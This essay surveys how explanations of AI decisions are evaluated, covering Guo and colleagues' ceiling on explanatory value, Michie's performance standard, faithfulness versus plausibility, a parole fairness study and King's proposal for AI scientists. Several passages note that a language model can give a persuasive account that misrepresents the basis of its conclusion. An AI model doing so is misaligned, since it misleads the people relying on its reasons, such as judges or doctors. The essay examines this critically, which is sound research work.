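A ceiling calculated from the AI's inputs is too low if people have useful information that isn't in those inputs. For example, a doctor can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, which may not be in the records. Guo and colleagues propose checking for this by giving the ideal agent people's decisions as well as the AI's inputs. If its score rises from, say, 80 to 83, people must know something that isn't in the inputs, and 83 becomes the new ceiling.

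This recovers only the private knowledge that shows up in decisions. If a doctor notices the breathing, weighs it against other signs and decides against a biopsy, only the "no" is recorded, so the true ceiling could be higher than 83.

Private knowledge also affects which explanations are useful. Telling a doctor that the AI is often wrong provides little information about any particular patient, but it may prompt the doctor to rely on what only they have noticed. Guo and colleagues use this to dispute Fok and Weld's view that explanations help by letting people verify the answer. They have a point about private knowledge, but their ceiling does not account for effort, which matters a great deal in practice. In the maze studies, the drawn path and the written directions had the same theoretical value, but only the drawing was easy to check.

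### Estimating the ceiling from limited data

Researchers have to estimate from data how often each state goes with each set of facts. This is simple with two facts about each applicant. It is harder with reviews, because every review is a different text, and an agent that has seen each text once, with its label, can memorise the answers and score 100%.

To prevent this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases and treat each group as a single case. They estimate the frequencies on half of the data and test the agent on the other half. They then choose the highest-scoring grouping whose scores on the two halves differ by no more than about one point.

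The ceiling applies to an agent that sees only the groups. If the grouping ignores a useful detail, such as sarcasm, a person who reads the full review could exceed the ceiling. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend showing participants the grouped version in any trial that uses the ceiling. They could not do so for the two review studies because the participants had already read the full reviews. The hotel-review estimate, by contrast, may be too high. With two possible answers, the baseline is at least 50%, so a theoretic value of about 50 points implies a ceiling near 100%. That is possible, but the AI in the original study reached only 87%.

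### Choosing what counts as a good decision

The ceiling also depends on how one scores mistakes. The loan example counted both kinds of mistake equally. Suppose instead that turning away someone who would have repaid is nine times as bad as lending to someone who won't. The lender should then accept anyone with more than a 10% chance of repaying. Even the riskiest group repays 12% of the time, so the lender should accept everyone. The facts on the form no longer change any decision, so the theoretic value falls from 24 points to zero.

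Doctors face this problem when they weigh a missed illness differently in younger and older patients. Guo and colleagues suggest that researchers who are unsure of the right weights repeat the calculation for a range of them and report the lowest value. One explanation is more informative than another for every purpose if its value is at least as high under all the weights. However, extreme weights usually make the same action best for everyone, as they did for the lender, so the lowest value will often be zero unless researchers first rule those weights out.

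Participants also need to know how they will be scored. Hullman complains that researchers often give people one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. Bansal's participants could not earn a bonus by copying the AI, so anyone who wanted one had a reason to overrule it, even when following it was more likely to be right. The re-analysis, however, scored them only on accuracy.

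## Is better performance the right test of an explanation?

Guo and colleagues' ceiling limits how far an explanation can raise people's scores. That matters only if raising scores is what explanations are for. The argument that it is runs as follows:

- Explanations exist to give people understanding.
- Understanding shows in what people can do.
- Therefore an explanation that improves nothing people can do has failed.

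If the argument works, it shows only that a good explanation must improve performance. Improvement isn't enough to make an explanation good, because scores can rise without anyone understanding anything new. Many trials still count any rise as a success.

### What understanding lets people do

The idea that people show understanding through what they can do has good support. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose defining understanding in the field by certain human abilities. People are poor judges of whether they understand something, so asking them is unreliable. Someone may feel sure they know how a lock works until they have to draw one. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, mentions this tendency to overestimate one's own understanding, known as the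 "illusion of explanatory depth".

One test can't show that an explanation improves nothing, because people may have improved at something the test didn't measure. People who saw the workings of the two-feature apartment model became much better at guessing the model's price, but no better at estimating the real price. If a trial had measured only their estimates of the real price, the explanation would have appeared to do nothing.

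Stuart argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that practical understanding requires skills, not just abilities. For Stuart, a skill is specific to a task, learnable, and partly under a person's control, and the person must be responsible for having it. Someone whose answers improve only because a display steers them towards a good model's answers would presumably lack practical understanding on this account.

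### Good explanations that change nothing

A correct explanation of merge sort won't help a programmer who already knows the algorithm, someone who can't read the notation, or someone too tired after an hour-long session to take it in. Their failure to improve doesn't make the explanation unsound.

Defenders of the standard reply that researchers should name the people and the task before claiming that an explanation works. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want interpretability researchers to judge their work by the decisions it makes possible outside the field, and their checklist begins with a clear goal and an audience. A clinician, for instance, needs reasons in terms of clinical features, while an auditor needs a summary of the whole system. Once the audience is clear, a null result among experts shows only that the explanation doesn't help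 experts. Participants' tiredness is a weaker excuse for a null result, because an explanation meant for doctors at the end of a night shift is no use if it works only on rested people.

This standard needs to be applied carefully. Orgad and colleagues count the AlphaZero study among strongly validated work, although the study had no comparison group of players who practised without AlphaZero's solutions.

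### Appeals, blame and curiosity

People also want explanations for reasons other than doing a task better. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several uses of explanations between people, including learning, teaching, checking what the other person believes, assigning blame and persuading. *Information That Matters* adds assessing a system's values and contesting its decisions.

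Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan, and the explanation shows that the model counted a debt the applicant had already repaid. The applicant is no better at predicting who repays loans, but can now appeal. Researchers could still measure this benefit by planting errors in applicants' files and counting how many people find them with and without an explanation. This keeps Michie's comparison and changes only the task. Explanations used to assign blame could be tested the same way, by asking investigators to identify the cause of an accident when researchers already know it.

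Some purposes of explanation don't fit even this wider version of the test. A prisoner may have a right to know why a board refused parole, whether or not the reasons give any grounds for appeal. It would be strange to withhold the reasons because a study had found that they made no difference to appeals.

In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) imagine a task that AI performs and checks more reliably without human help. Using an explanation to make people more accurate at the task would then achieve nothing practical, because their accuracy would no longer affect the result. Zhu, Lu and Ding argue that people would still need understanding to work out what they want, govern collective choices and satisfy their curiosity. Community representatives considering a public investment, for example, need to know who gains and who bears the risks, however good the forecast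 is. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, and the Association for Human Mathematics responded by calling for a science "that centers human understanding". Someone could study one of those proofs out of curiosity without trying to outperform the AI.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate their approach with two hypothetical cases, so they have no evidence yet that it produces understanding. They warn that finding an explanation clear does not demonstrate understanding, and they still ask for evidence that suits the purpose. They would let people explore out of curiosity without a formal assessment, but even a curious mathematician might try to prove a variant of the theorem to check whether they had followed the proof.

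### A false story that raises accuracy

Whether a higher score is enough is a separate question. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right in 90 of 100 cases. People accept 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and give the opposite answer in the remaining cases. They accept 63 right answers and reject 3 wrong ones, so they get 66 cases right.

Now the developer attaches an invented story to every answer. The story is wrong about how the model works and contains nothing useful about the case, but it is fluent, and people accept 95% of the answers. They get 85.5 + 0.5 = 86 right. In a trial, this would appear as an explanatory effect of +20 points.

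If a is the share of answers people accept and q is the model's accuracy, then:

accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

When the story raises acceptance from a₀ to a₁, the effect is:

E = (a₁ − a₀) × (2q − 1)

The same story adds only 5 points when the model is right 60% of the time, and it subtracts 5 when the model is right 40% of the time. The effect depends on how persuasive the story is and how accurate the model is, not on whether the story is true. Real explanations can persuade in this way, since people often find a language model's reasons convincing even when its answer is wrong.

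One reply is to score the cases where the AI is wrong separately. That exposes the invented story, because accuracy on those cases falls from 30% to 5%. It would not expose an example from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they follow the model more often when they should. Suppose they accept 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones:

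| Shown with the answer | Accuracy when the model is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| Invented story | 95% | 5% | 86% |
| Random words or punctuation | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |

With the heat map, people do better on both kinds of case and beat the model's own 90%. But the highlighted words played no special part in the model's decisions. To produce such a map, a system would need information about when the model was wrong, so the map acts as a warning of the model's errors, which even an ideal reasoner could use.

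This does no harm to someone who only wants right answers. But a judge who relies on the map to see why a model rated a defendant as likely to reoffend could be badly misled, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in such cases. They conclude that researchers should not use people's performance to measure faithfulness. That seems right, though performance can still measure usefulness.

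Another reply is to test people after removing the help. Without the model and its display, users of either false explanation would probably fall back to their unaided accuracy, because they had learned nothing about the task. But even this test does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a patient's age, but its explanation points to a shadow on the lung. A student who learns to look for such shadows may diagnose better afterwards, even though the explanation was false about the model. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) allows for cases like this. It says the choice between the two qualities depends on the use, and that plausible explanations are desirable for learning.

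### Requiring faithfulness as well

The most direct defence is to require explanations to be faithful and also to help people make better decisions. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) take this position in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They argue that neither quality can replace the other, and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

They also suggest treating a language model's explanation as an argument for people to evaluate, rather than as an account of how the model reached its conclusion. These two positions are hard to reconcile. A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's scan, whether or not the model used that argument, but an engineer who wants to repair the model needs to know what it actually used. Faithfulness therefore seems essential for decisions about the model, and less so for decisions about the world when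 people can check the reasons themselves.

Faithfulness is also hard to measure. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, tests that delete the words an explanation marks as important are unreliable for language models. A model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs, or change its answer because a comma was removed. It may also keep its answer after the important words are deleted, by relying on what it learned in training. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, because every explanation simplifies. They want the field to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. A rule that explanations must be faithful would then need a threshold, and nobody has agreed on one.

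### Parole decisions judged by fairness

Researchers can also measure outcomes other than accuracy. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole. The researchers built the candidates' profiles from real criminal records, copying each criminal history across black and white, male and female candidates so that neither race nor sex predicted reoffending.

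Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias, in an order that varied between participants. The AI was simulated. Its recommendations were designed to be right half the time, and the charts showed randomly generated data, so neither could help participants predict who would reoffend.

| | Alone | Recommendation | Recommendation and bias chart |
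|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Gap in accuracy between races | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap in accuracy between sexes | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Usability score out of 100 | 76 | 73 | 65 |

Adding the chart to the recommendation had no real effect on accuracy, but it appeared to make decisions fairer and made the system harder to use. A researcher who measured only one of these outcomes could have called the chart useless, beneficial or harmful, depending on which one.

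The fairness result is doubtful, however. The researchers recorded the size of each person's gap regardless of which group it favoured, and chance produces larger gaps when people make fewer decisions. Someone who treats both races alike and is right 60% of the time might judge four candidates of each race and get three right in one group and two in the other, which is already a gap of 25 points. Chance alone would give them an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The gaps in the table are no larger than that, so there may have been no bias to reduce. Daish and colleagues report that they simulated the effect of the unequal numbers beforehand and found it non-significant. Using the same number of decisions in each condition would have removed the doubt.

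Their headline result also compares the chart with no AI, so it cannot isolate what the chart adds. They describe the chart's advantage over the recommendation alone as marginal.

Measuring more outcomes also gives researchers more chances to find a favourable one, so choosing the outcome beforehand matters. Daish and colleagues corrected for 12 tests.

### Evidence that a process is reliable

Complementary performance faces similar objections as a standard. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) ask when someone, such as a patient, has good reason to accept a prediction that a doctor made with an AI's help. They answer that the process behind the prediction must be reliable, meaning that it usually gives adequate results for that task. They treat a record of beating both the doctor alone and the AI alone as evidence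 that the process is reliable, but not as what makes it reliable ("evidential rather than constitutive").

Complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, can't be necessary for a reliable process. No team can beat an AI that never errs, yet a person who always defers to that AI is using a reliable process. Complementary performance isn't sufficient either. If a person is right 30% of the time, an AI 35% and the two together 40%, they have achieved it but are still wrong most of the time.

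The usual yes-or-no measure also ignores cost. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting it:

net gain = min(L_person, L_AI) − L_team − λc

Each L measures errors, c is the extra time or other resources that working together takes, and λ is the smallest improvement per unit of those resources that an institution considers worthwhile. Suppose that in 100 cases a doctor makes 20 errors, an AI makes 15 and the two together make 12, three fewer than the AI alone. If working together takes an extra 60 minutes and the hospital wants at least one fewer error for every ten minutes (λ = 0.1 per minute), the net gain is 3 − 0.1 × 60 = −3, so the collaboration isn't worth the time by the hospital's standard.

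Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to require complementary performance, because institutions might sacrifice the wider reliability of their decisions to achieve it. Similar caution applies to the explanatory effect, since a gain of two points may not justify the time people spend reading explanations.

### Teaching scientists what a machine has found

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, proposes applying Michie's standard to AI scientists, which are systems that form hypotheses, design and carry out experiments, and revise their beliefs. King wants ultra-strong learning to be "a central objective" for these systems, so that people don't have to accept machine discoveries on authority. The strongest test would be whether scientists who had learned from the AI could solve problems, make predictions or design experiments that they couldn't before.

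King requires explanations to be faithful to the evidence and reasoning behind a discovery, as well as to improve performance, because a language model can give a persuasive account that misrepresents the basis of its conclusion. Mathematicians and biologists may need different explanations of the same result, so the AI should adapt its teaching to what they know. King would also report explanation separately from correctness, novelty and safety, because a single score would hide trade-offs.

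This answers the objections about audience and persuasion in principle, but running the test would be harder. Muggleton and colleagues could mark their students' answers because they already knew the rule. Scientists who had learned a new principle might have to wait for experiments to show whether their predictions were right. A self-learning group would need the same data and comparable time, possibly months. In a specialised field, there may not be enough qualified people for two groups.

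### How strong a claim to make

Michie's standard should not be used to define an explanation. If a text counted as an explanation only when it improved someone's performance, the same paragraph might qualify for a student in the morning but not late at night. The random highlights that raised accuracy on hotel reviews by seven points would also count under this definition. Michie's own categories classify learning programs, and a program that fails to be ultra-strong can still be strong.

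The standard is more reasonable as a condition for claiming that an explanation is useful. Anyone who claims that an explanation helps doctors diagnose should show that doctors diagnose better with it than comparable doctors do without it. The standard doesn't apply to explanations that people want out of curiosity or as a matter of right, because nobody has claimed that those improve performance. Even the invented story meets the standard if the claim is only that it helps people get more answers right with that particular model. Claiming that people understand the model also requires evidence that the explanation is faithful to it, and claiming that they have learned the task requires testing them without the explanation.

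The weakest version treats performance as one measure among several, and Orgad and colleagues come close to it. They want usefulness to become a common standard, but don't require every piece of research to meet it. They accept David Bau's defense of curiosity-driven research, which is that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights. This policy is sensible for research, where a finding with no obvious use may matter years later. It is riskier for a product that doctors are about to use on patients, because a developer who can choose among measures can advertise high satisfaction ratings and never test whether diagnoses improve.
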